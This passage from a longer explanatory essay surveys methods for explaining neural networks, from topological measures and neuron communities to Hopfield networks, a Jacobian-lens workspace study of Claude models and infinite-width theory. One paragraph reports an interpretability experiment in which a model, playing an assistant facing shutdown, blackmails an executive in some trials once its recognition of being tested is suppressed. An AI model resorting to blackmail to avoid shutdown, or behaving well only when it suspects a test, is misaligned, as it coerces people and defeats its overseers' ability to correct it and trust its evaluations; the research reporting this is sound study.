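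Rabiza considers this one of the clearest cases of manipulation in the field and concludes that adding the loop is sufficient to improve generalisation. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the normal version scored 11% despite having the same design and amount of training as the networks in which Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson first found the loop. The presence of a loop therefore can't explain the difference, although a cleaner loop might.

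The improvement might also come from edge detection, since the idealised filters both form a loop and detect edges, while random filters do neither. Researchers could separate these two properties by rotating the whole loop at random in the space of filters, which would keep its shape exactly but turn the edges into arbitrary patterns. If the rotated filters did no better than random ones, edge detection would explain the improvement rather than the loop.

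Another of their experiments has the same ambiguity. They added the outputs of fixed filters to a network's input images. Filters from the idealised loop improved accuracy on SVHN the most and made training about 3.5 times faster. Filters from a Klein bottle, a more complicated surface, helped less, and random filters helped least.

The remaining evidence is correlational. Networks trained on SVHN had a longer-lived loop than those trained on MNIST (1.27 against 1.10), and one SVHN-trained network scored 54% when tested on MNIST. But SVHN images are more varied than MNIST images, which could produce both the longer-lived loop and the better transfer.

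### Predicting accuracy from correlated activity

A functional graph joins units whose activations rise and fall together, whether or not a connection runs between them. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues, 2022) defines the distance between two units as 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation. On the four possible inputs, h1 in the exclusive-or network outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, and h2 outputs 0, 0, 0, 1. Their correlation is 1/3, so the distance between them is 2/3. No connection joins them, but both depend on x1 + x2.

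Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, used functional graphs to estimate the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. They applied persistent homology to each graph and calculated the average life of its holes, λ, and the average midpoint between their appearance and disappearance, μ. They then fitted a straight-line formula:

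estimated gap = c1·λ + c2·μ + c3

Networks with longer-lived holes tended to have smaller gaps (average correlation −0.76), while those whose holes had higher midpoints tended to have larger gaps (average correlation 0.82). When Corneanu and colleagues left out one case at a time and estimated its test performance from the rest, the mean error was 8.45 percentage points for recognising objects, 5.52 for recognising facial movements and 4.60 for labelling the parts of an image.

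The method needs no test data for the network being assessed, but researchers need test results from other networks to fit its three constants. It is also much less reliable on unfamiliar data. When Corneanu and colleagues left out the whole CIFAR-100 dataset, the mean error for one type of network was 22.46 points. They advise people who have a separate test set to use it.

Ballester and colleagues extended the approach to larger networks by sampling 3,000 units at a time. Their topological measures predicted 56% of the variation in the gap among 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and 93% among 54 networks trained on SVHN. The gap can be predicted accurately without topology. A rival method, which measures how well a network performs on altered versions of its training images, predicted 97% of the variation on CIFAR-10 and 89% on SVHN.

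Depth explains some of the measures' success. It strongly influences the gap, and the networks clustered by depth when Ballester and colleagues plotted their measures. The measures still tracked performance among networks of equal depth, so they capture more than depth. The best predictors were the averages and spreads of the values at which features appeared and disappeared, while measures that emphasised long-lived holes did worse. The short-lived holes that analysts usually discard as noise seem to carry useful information here.

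All of this evidence is correlational. Craver objects that links based on correlation do not represent working parts, and his objection applies directly to functional graphs. Manipulation would also be difficult because, as Rabiza points out, changing one topological property of a trained network would change many others.

### Communities in language models

Large language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and blocks of ordinary neurons. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head and neuron adds its output to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, which later components read. Almost every component can therefore affect every later one, so the architecture graph is little help in identifying which pairs communicate.

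Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, estimates this from the weights alone. If W is the matrix with which one component writes to the stream and R is the matrix with which another reads from it, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where the bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. For two neurons, C measures how closely the direction in which one writes matches the direction in which the other reads. If the directions were random, the average of C² would be exactly 1/d, where d is the length of the stream. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so C would typically be about 0.04. This baseline is a mathematical necessity. It is an empirical finding that 70 to 89% of pairs of heads in the models Wang examined lie far above or below it.

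Wang grouped attention heads into communities by their coupling. Ablating one community destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy text from earlier in the prompt. That community contained all five of the model's induction heads, which researchers already knew to be responsible for copying, so the result is a good check on the map of couplings but doesn't show on its own that the rest of the community matters. Wang also used the map to pick out a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Deleting it removed 82 to 96% of the copying ability in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

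Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started from the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They ran it on ten million prompts and estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction. They linked influential neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and used an algorithm to find communities of up to 128 neurons. They then tested these communities on another ten million prompts. A community passed if setting its neurons to 0 changed the prediction substantially, and setting most of the other neurons in the same layers to 0 largely preserved it.

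One community of neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential", but without these neurons it predicts "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested six of the community's neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Ablating all six changed the probability of the model's preferred token, which averaged 0.57, by an average of 0.42. Ablating six random neurons had almost no effect. When they kept these six and four others that matter on many prompts, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers, the probability changed by 0.08. Ablating any one of the six had little effect, so their contributions seem to be redundant.

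This is much better evidence than a correlation. But Shilov and colleagues intervened on neurons and used the graph only to choose which ones to test. Their explanation describes what six neurons do, so it is an account of a circuit rather than a topological explanation. It is also only a partial account of the model, since a community explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the test prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%.

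### The microprocessor test

Ablation can also mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it ran three video games, so they had the full wiring diagram and a full record of activity. Removing some transistors individually stopped only one game. A neuroscientist might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", but it performs a basic operation that isn't specific to that game. Other analyses found real patterns, including the chip's clock signal, but none revealed how the chip works, including how instructions control its registers and arithmetic unit.

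There are good reasons not to assume that methods that fail on a chip will fail in the same way on a trained network. What a chip does depends on the program in its memory, so there is no reason for any transistor to be specific to one game. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, so particular units could well serve a particular behaviour. Networks also tend to keep working after damage, whereas a single missing transistor can stop a chip. These reasons are weaker for language models, because their behaviour depends on the prompt somewhat as a chip's depends on its program.

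The number of behaviours tested also matters. Three games are too few to show that a transistor is specific to one of them. Shilov and colleagues checked their "an" community against millions of varied prompts. It passed their tests on 20,339 of these, and 99.7% of those ended in "an". A transistor that performs a basic operation would be very unlikely to look so specific across that many programs.

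It makes sense to try a method first on a system that people already understand. Wang did this with the induction heads. Shilov and colleagues did it with neurons that other researchers had linked to arithmetic, and their 40 top-ranked neurons included 60.7% to 93.3% of those neurons, depending on the task. This check is less secure than one on a chip, because the list of arithmetic neurons came from another analysis of the trained model and not from a designer's plan.

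## Explaining behaviour by the collective activity of units

Doerig and colleagues attribute a network's perceptual and cognitive abilities to what many units do together. An explanation at this level replaces a long list of activations with a few quantities that depend on all the units. The clearest success of this approach is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities* (1982). This recurrent network works as a memory that restores a stored pattern when it starts from a damaged version.

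### The Hopfield network

Each unit i has a state s_i, which is either 1 or −1. The connection between units i and j has the same weight in both directions (w_ij = w_ji), and no unit connects to itself. The units update one at a time. Unit i calculates

h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j

and changes its state to 1 if h_i is positive or −1 if h_i is negative. If h_i is 0, the unit keeps its state. Hopfield gave each state of the whole network a single number, its energy:

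E = −½ Σ_ij w_ij s_i s_j

No update can raise the energy. For each partner j, unit i appears in the sum twice, as w_ij s_i s_j and as w_ji s_j s_i. These terms are equal because the weights are symmetric, so after multiplication by −½, all the terms that involve unit i add up to −s_i h_i. A unit flips only when its state has the opposite sign to h_i, so these terms equal |h_i| before the flip. The flip does not change h_i, so they equal −|h_i| afterwards, and the energy falls by 2|h_i|. If the unit does not flip, the energy stays the same. Since every flip lowers the energy and the network has finitely many states, the network must eventually stop changing.

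To store a pattern p in N units, we set w_ij = p_i p_j / N. Suppose four units store (1, −1, 1, −1) and start from (1, −1, 1, 1), where only the last unit is wrong. Its weights from the other three units are −¼, ¼ and −¼, so its weighted sum is h_4 = −¼ − ¼ − ¼ = −0.75. The last unit flips to −1, which completes the pattern. The energy falls from 0 to −1.5, a drop of twice |h_4|. The other three units already have the same signs as their sums, so none of them flips.

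No single weight explains this recovery. If we delete any one of the six connections, the network still restores the pattern from the same starting state.

### A test for collective variables

A single number, the overlap m, predicts most of what this small network does. It is the sum of p_i s_i over all units, which equals the number of units that match the stored pattern minus the number that do not. Across the network's 16 possible states, m takes only five values.

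| m | Number of states | Energy | Where the network ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | the stored pattern |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | the stored pattern |
| 0 | 6 | 0.5 | depends on which unit updates first |
| −2 | 4 | 0 | the pattern with every sign reversed |
| −4 | 1 | −1.5 | the pattern with every sign reversed |

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes a test for such variables. A good collective variable compresses the description of a system and still predicts its behaviour. It also "screens off" the details beneath it, so once we know the variable, the details add nothing to the prediction. Bulk quantities such as pressure pass this test because engineers can use them to predict a flow without following any molecule. The overlap, m, passes for ten of the 16 states, since it makes no difference which unit is wrong. It fails for the other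 six, where m = 0 and the order of updates decides the outcome.

A Hopfield network can store several patterns if each weight is the sum of p_i p_j / N over all the patterns. When a large network recalls one of P random patterns, the sum at each unit contains a signal of size 1 towards the correct state, plus noise from the other patterns, typically of size √(P/N). In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (1985), Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated that recall works up to about 0.138 patterns per unit, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units. Just below this limit, the network settles with fewer than 2% of its units wrong. If slightly more patterns are stored, each error adds to the noise at other units, and the network drifts far from the pattern.

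This limit explains why a memory that has worked well can fail abruptly after storing a few more patterns. Examining a single weight would not reveal the reason, because each weight combines contributions from every pattern. The calculation averages over random patterns, much as the statistical theories in the next section average over random weights.

### Finding the fixed points of a trained network

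Training rarely produces symmetric weights, so most trained recurrent networks have no energy function like Hopfield's. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed a method that doesn't need one. They treat all the activations at one moment as a single point x. For a network that updates in steps, let F(x) be the point it moves to next while its input stays constant. The method has three steps:

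1. **Find the fixed points, where F(x) = x.** An optimisation program starts from many states that the network has visited and adjusts each one to reduce q(x) = ½‖F(x) − x‖². It has found a fixed point if q reaches 0. If q is merely very small, it has found a slow point, where activity lingers.
2. **Linearise around each one.** After one step, a small displacement d from a fixed point becomes roughly Ad, where A is the matrix of derivatives of F at that point. Activity returns to the fixed point along directions that A shrinks and leaves it along directions that A stretches.
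3. **Read off the computation.** Researchers work out which output goes with each stable fixed point, and which inputs move the network from one to another.

A single unit that feeds its activation back to itself is enough to illustrate this. Its next activation is tanh(2x + u), where x is its current activation and u is the input. With no input, the fixed points are 0, 0.96 and −0.96. The derivative at 0 is 2, so small displacements double and activity moves away. At the other two fixed points the derivative is about 0.17, so small displacements shrink to about a sixth of their size at each step.

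If the unit starts at 0.96 and receives an input of −3 for one step, its activation drops to −0.80 and then settles at −0.96. If the input is −1 instead, the activation drops only to 0.72 and then returns to 0.96. The unit therefore stores the sign of the last strong pulse, and weak pulses do not change the stored sign.

Sussillo and Barak trained a much larger network to store the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three signs. Saddle points lay between them, which draw activity in along most directions and push it out along a few. A pulse on one input moved the activity past a saddle to the fixed point for the new combination. This explains how the network stores and changes its memory without assigning a role to any individual unit.

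### Do networks trained on the same task work alike?

An explanation is more useful if it also applies to other trained networks. In *Universality and Individuality in Neural Dynamics across Large Populations of Recurrent Networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of networks with different architectures on three simple tasks. The geometry of the networks' activity varied considerably with the architecture, but the arrangement of fixed points and the transitions between them were often the same.

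Other studies found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions to several tasks, although the solutions fell into a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures among networks trained on the same task with the same measure of error. In most runs, the units that produced a slow rhythm were relatively independent of the rest, while other features varied. Analysing only one of these networks would not have shown which features the task tends to produce.

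Training details can favour one kind of solution over another. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) analyses a simple model that has to recall a stimulus. Pressure to use weights efficiently leads to a solution in which the input, the recurrent weights and the output all share one direction, so a single number describes the memory. Pressure to use activity efficiently leads to a solution that briefly amplifies the stimulus and spreads it over many patterns of activity. Both solutions recall the stimulus, but a search for one collective variable would succeed only in the first.

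Similar dynamics don't imply similar weights either. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that more complex tasks made the dynamics of trained networks more alike and their weights less alike. The same collective explanation may therefore hold for many networks with different circuits.

### Where the approach breaks down

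Hopfield's proof fails without symmetric weights. Suppose one unit always copies a second, while the second always takes the opposite state to the first. If they take turns updating, starting from (1, 1), they pass through (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) before returning to (1, 1). No energy function can fall with every flip, because the network returns to its starting state. The network has no fixed point, and the right description of its behaviour is a cycle.

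Changing inputs cause a different problem, because the fixed points depend on the input. The single unit above has two stable fixed points when its input is 0. If the input stays at −1, only the negative one remains. One step of this input leaves a stored positive sign unchanged, but three steps in a row reverse it. An analysis of the unit without input would not reveal this reversal. In a network that receives a new input at every step, activity may never come close to any fixed point.

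In a chaotic network, tiny differences between states grow quickly. A summary that leaves out those differences can predict the network's activity only for a short time, although it may still predict averages.

Listing a network's fixed points also becomes impractical as the number of relevant dimensions grows. A network that stores 3 independent signs needs 8 stable fixed points, but one that stores 30 needs 2^30, or more than a billion. "The network stores each sign separately" is a much better explanation, but finding it requires dividing the activity into parts, which a list of fixed points does not do.

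### From recurrent networks to transformers

In a single pass, a transformer's activity moves through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. Because no single rule F repeats, the activity has no fixed points to settle into. When the model generates text, the input also changes from one pass to the next, because each new token is added to it. Researchers can still look for collective variables in the residual stream.

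Jumps in performance are poor evidence of such a variable. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. They point out that a computer program missing only its final loop also goes suddenly from failure to success when someone adds the loop. The bulk properties of a gas come from simple, nearly identical molecules, but training adjusts every weight in a network individually, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether a shorter description exists.

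Krakauer and colleagues take more interest in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contained a representation of the board. Even for this model, they found the evidence incomplete in 2025, because another study had described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that it caused the model's choice of moves.

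### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report much stronger causal evidence from Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They start from global workspace theory, which concerns how information becomes available to conscious thought in the brain. It holds that specialised processes run in parallel, largely in isolation, and that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a workspace that many of them can read. They study only this function and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

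To find such a workspace, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts and combined it with the matrix that turns the final layer into a score for each token. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the "spider" direction to the residual stream makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" at some point. The J-space is the set of all activations that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

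In one prompt, the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers using the lens. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step and got the expected new answer in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

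Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the swap would work equally well with any direction that carries the same concept. They derived a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%. This fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space activity at its original value, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

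If the J-space is a shared workspace, many operations should be able to use the same concept in it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded only 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number tokens are not the ones it uses.

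Other behaviour did not depend on the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, the model gave "Hola" as the word for "hello" in the passage's language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it gave "Bonjour". But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the swap. In a broader test, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers. The most extensive version reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected the model's ability to classify sentiment or extract answers from a text.

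### Does the J-space form a workspace?

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, reviewed these findings with colleagues at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They see many parallels with the brain but also important differences. One difference is that recurrent loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace, while a transformer has no such loops within a pass. They add that successive layers might play a similar role to successive moments in the brain.

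They also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model mixtures of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. This resembles a Hopfield network settling into one of two stable states, although the transformer does so over successive layers instead of by repeating one rule.

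Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness question whether the J-space is a single thing. They accept that some representations in these models are available for report and reasoning, but a unified workspace would also need shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how its contents affect the rest of the model. The lens selects directions that influence future tokens, so one would expect those directions to have wide effects even if each worked through a different mechanism.

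Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence of shared mechanisms. They identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best copied lens directions from token to token. In one experiment, they added a concept's lens direction to the model's activity during a prompt, then asked the model which concept it detected. Ablating the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues consider this evidence promising but inconclusive, because the heads were chosen by average scores and might carry only part of the J-space.

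Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered a simpler explanation of the swaps: the directions for "France" and "Paris" might overlap. Swapping "France" for another country would then change the answer directly, without an intermediate step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which Nanda finds fairly convincing evidence against this explanation. But when he and two colleagues repeated the test on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects that their questions were too easy to require an intermediate step.

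In the rest of their replication, they reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and found a weak effect on what the model reported, but the experiments on arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed. Nanda thinks these failures could reflect mistakes in the replication or a less capable model. He still finds the case for some kind of working memory compelling, and expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives.

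Nanda is more cautious about experiments in which the model writes long responses. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. After the researchers removed lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did so in 13 of 180. The share of trials in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. Nanda points out that the intervention might simply have made the model less likely to write such words, which would have affected the rest of its response.

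The J-space meets part of Krakauer and colleagues' test. It is a much shorter description than the full activity, and on two-step questions it screens off most of the information about the intermediate concept in the rest of the activity. It does not do this for ordinary text continuation, where the model wrote Spanish whatever the J-space contained. The J-space also lacks a rule of its own for what happens next. In the four-unit Hopfield network, m is usually enough to work out the final state. Gurnee and colleagues can read "spider" at one layer and 8 at a later one, but they still have to run the layers in between to get from one to the other.

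## Statistical theories of large networks

Statistical theories of deep networks replace millions of individual weights with a few averages, such as the variance of the sums in a layer, and use these to predict how a typical network of a given size and design will behave. The calculation of the Hopfield network's storage limit treats patterns in much the same way.

Such averages are more reliable in wider networks. An average over N units typically differs from its expected value by a fraction of about 1/√N, or 10% for 100 units and 1% for 10,000. Theorists often start with infinitely many units, where the averages are exact. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and apply to real quantities of gas. Many theorists likewise regard a real network as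 a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis, and admit that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

A theory of typical networks may not explain a particular trained one. It could explain why networks of a certain depth fail to learn without explaining why one trained network mistakes a particular dog for a cat. Conclusions reached by averaging over random weights are about a population of networks. To get estimates about a single network, researchers can keep its weights fixed and average over inputs instead.

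### A signal passing through random weights

Engineers set a network's weights at random before training it. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues used this randomness in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) to work out how deep a network can be and still learn. They started from a formula by Ben Poole and colleagues for how the size of a signal changes from layer to layer.

Suppose every layer has N units. Each weight is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias has mean 0 and variance σ_b². Unit i adds up its weighted inputs and its bias,

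z_i = Σ_j W_ij y_j + b_i

and outputs φ(z_i), where φ is its activation function. The variances of independent terms add. Each input y_j contributes σ_w² y_j²/N, so all N inputs together contribute σ_w² times the average of y_j².

That average depends on the layer below. In a wide layer, each sum z is approximately Gaussian, because it adds many small independent terms. If the sums in layer l − 1 have variance q_(l−1), they behave like √q_(l−1) · g, where g is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance in layer l is therefore

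q_l = σ_w² · average of φ(√q_(l−1) · g)² + σ_b²

ReLU sets the negative half of the Gaussian values to zero, so the average of φ² is q_(l−1)/2. In a ReLU network without biases, each layer therefore multiplies the variance by σ_w²/2.

| σ_w² | Factor per layer | Variance after 20 layers, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.00000095 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
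| 3 | 1.5 | 3,325 |

The variance shrinks about a millionfold in 20 layers when σ_w² = 1 and stays the same at any depth when σ_w² = 2. The error signals that backpropagation sends back through the layers change by the same factor, because ReLU has slope 1 for half of the units and 0 for the rest. Training therefore makes only tiny corrections to the weights at σ_w² = 1, while at σ_w² = 3 the corrections are enormous and training becomes unstable.

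### How deep a network can be and still train

A network also has to keep different inputs distinguishable. Schoenholz and colleagues studied this for bounded activation functions such as tanh, for which the variance settles at a fixed value q*. They followed two inputs through the same random network and found that one number determines what happens to a small difference between them:

χ = σ_w² · average of φ′(√q* · g)²

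Here φ′ is the slope of the activation function. If χ is below 1, differences between inputs shrink until all inputs look the same, which is called the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, differences grow until even similar inputs look unrelated, which is called the chaotic phase. During backpropagation, each layer also multiplies the variance of the error signals by χ. Over 240 layers, χ = 0.9 reduces that variance by a factor of about 100 billion, and χ = 1.1 increases it by a factor of about 9 billion.

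In the ordered phase, the similarity of two inputs approaches its final value over a typical depth of

ξ = −1/log χ

which is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers for χ = 0.99. At χ = 1, known as the edge of chaos, ξ is infinite. Schoenholz and colleagues predicted that a network would train only if it was not much deeper than ξ. They tested this on networks with 10 to 300 layers and a range of weight variances, and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ. This would be about 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 600 for χ = 0.99. They derived ξ from the theory, but the factor of 6 came from the experiments, and they did not know the reason for it.

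The theory also predicts that dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the edge of chaos. Two copies of the same input pass through different sets of active units, so they drift apart even in a network that would otherwise preserve them. When Schoenholz and colleagues dropped only 1% of units, they could no longer train networks much deeper than about 100 layers.

*Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) reports that other researchers have extended the analysis to convolutional, recurrent and residual networks. The original depth limit applies to plain layered networks, and engineers can avoid it by adding skip connections or rescaling the activity in each layer.

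Real networks also have finite width, which makes a typical network depart from the average in a consistent direction. Suppose each layer multiplies a difference by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the average difference stays the same. But a typical network has about as many factors of 0.5 as of 1.5, and each such pair multiplies the difference by 0.75. After 20 layers, a typical difference has shrunk to about 6% of its original size, while a few networks with very large differences keep the average at its original size. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) calculates this effect for real activation functions. In a network of width N, the effect adds a negative term proportional to 1/N to the growth rate of the logarithm of the difference, so the edge of chaos lies at a larger weight variance than the infinite-width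 theory gives.

Signal propagation gives a good explanation of why a particular deep network fails to train. Researchers can make the network train by changing σ_w² while keeping the architecture, data and learning rule the same. This is better evidence than the correlations between graph measures and accuracy, because the experimenters manipulated the supposed cause. But the depth limit was the same for handwritten digits and colour photographs, and a condition that doesn't depend on the data cannot explain what a network has learned from them. The formulas also assume independent random weights, but training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data.

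### The neural tangent kernel

A second group of theories follows the network through training. Let θ be the list of all its weights and biases, f_i its output for training example i, and y_i the correct output. For squared loss, the total error is

L = ½ Σ_i (f_i − y_i)²

Training in very small steps moves θ downhill:

dθ/dt = −Σ_j (f_j − y_j) ∇f_j

where ∇f_j lists how much the output for example j would change with each parameter. By the chain rule, the output for example i changes at the rate ∇f_i · dθ/dt. Substituting the line above gives

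df_i/dt = −Σ_j (∇f_i · ∇f_j)(f_j − y_j)

The table of products K_ij = ∇f_i · ∇f_j is the neural tangent kernel. In matrix form, the equation is

df/dt = −K(f − y)

K_ij measures how strongly an update on example j affects the output for example i. Suppose there are two examples, with K_11 = K_22 = 2 and K_12 = K_21 = 1. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, the two updates reinforce each other, and the errors shrink as e^(−3t). If one output is too high and the other too low by the same amount, the updates partly cancel, and the errors shrink only as e^(−t). After one unit of time, 5% of the error remains in the first case and 37% in the second. The rates 3 and 1 are the eigenvalues of K. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that the smallest eigenvalue sets the speed of convergence, since training isn't finished until the slowest-shrinking part of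 the error is gone.

The equation holds for any network trained in very small steps, but K normally changes as the weights change. Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that K stays constant in an infinitely wide network. The equation then has an exact solution, even though the network is a complicated function of its inputs.

### Why the features stay fixed

A network with one hidden layer shows why K does not change. With a single input x and N hidden units, the usual scaling of the output is

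f(x) = (1/√N) Σ_i a_i φ(w_i x)

where the random weights a_i and w_i are typically around 1 in size. Suppose training has to change the output by 1. If each hidden activation moves by about 1/√N in the helpful direction, each unit changes the output by 1/√N × 1/√N = 1/N. The N changes add up to 1. In a network with a million hidden units, each activation therefore has to change by only about 0.001. Because the hidden activations and weights hardly move, the gradients hardly move either, and K stays almost the same.

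The kernel K is an average over the hidden units, so the random differences between them cancel out. Two very wide networks with different initial weights have nearly the same kernel before training and keep it throughout.

The theory can explain individual predictions in this limit. If the network's outputs start at 0 and training continues until it fits all the examples, its output for a new input x is

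f(x) = Σ_j c_j K(x, x_j)

where the coefficients c solve Kc = y. In the two-example case, if both correct outputs are 1, each coefficient is 1/3. A new input with a kernel value of 1 for the first example and 0 for the second gets the output 1/3, all of which comes from the first example. Researchers use approximations based on this idea to trace a network's outputs to its training data.

This explains what one trained network does, but it describes the network as a weighted comparison with its training examples. It does not account for useful hidden units, because in this limit they remain almost as random as they were before training. Simon and colleagues add that the theory often overestimates how much data a network needs, since real networks learn features that make the task easier. They conclude that this is probably the wrong infinite-width limit to study. The theory may still fit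 fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model, because recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes the model in a nearly linear way. But the model learned its features before fine-tuning, and the theory does not explain how.

### Limits in which features change

In 2018, several groups of theorists avoided the problem by dividing the output by N instead of √N:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ_i a_i φ(w_i x)

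If each activation moved by only 1/√N, the output would now move by 1/√N as well, which vanishes as N grows. To change the output by 1, the activations have to change by about 1, so the hidden units must learn to respond differently to the inputs.

This is called the mean-field limit because the theory describes the whole population of units instead of each one. It specifies the fraction of units that have each combination of a and w, and training changes these fractions. The network's output is the average of aφ(wx) over the population. Greg Yang and Edward Hu later extended the approach to deep networks with the maximal update parameterization (μP), a set of rules for how initial weights and learning rates should change with width.

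Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 ReLU units to imitate a "teacher" network of three, changing only a multiplier on the larger network's output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the hidden units' weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three units. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, although the error still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy". A falling error therefore does not show that a network has learned the features a person would use to describe the task.

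μP has also been useful to engineers. When researchers trained transformers of different widths under the usual scaling, wider models needed lower learning rates. Under μP, the best learning rate was nearly the same at every width, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. The theory doesn't fully explain this success. It describes what happens as the width becomes infinite, while engineers need the best learning rate to settle down at widths they can afford.

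Networks also have more than one infinite-depth limit. Theorists can divide each layer's contribution to the residual stream by the depth or by the square root of the depth. Dividing by the depth makes the stream change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by the square root makes it change more like a random walk. Transformers trained under the two scalings reach qualitatively different solutions, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit matters more. The Discretization Hypothesis is hard to apply to a real network until theorists know which infinite network the real one approximates.

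### Learning one component at a time

Small initial weights have a further effect, which a network without activation functions makes easy to calculate. Suppose its output is abx, the product of two weights and the input, and the correct output is sx. If a and b start out equal and the inputs have variance 1, gradient descent changes their product u = ab according to

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

When u is tiny, it grows slowly, because a and b each have a small gradient when the other is small. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from 0.001, u takes 1.3 units of time to reach half of its final value if s = 3, and 3.5 units if s = 1.

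A deep linear network can contain many such products, one for each independent pattern in the data. Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved these networks in 2014 and showed that they learn the patterns one after another, starting with the strongest, so the error falls in steps separated by plateaus. Researchers have often seen networks with activation functions learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but there is no general solution for these networks.

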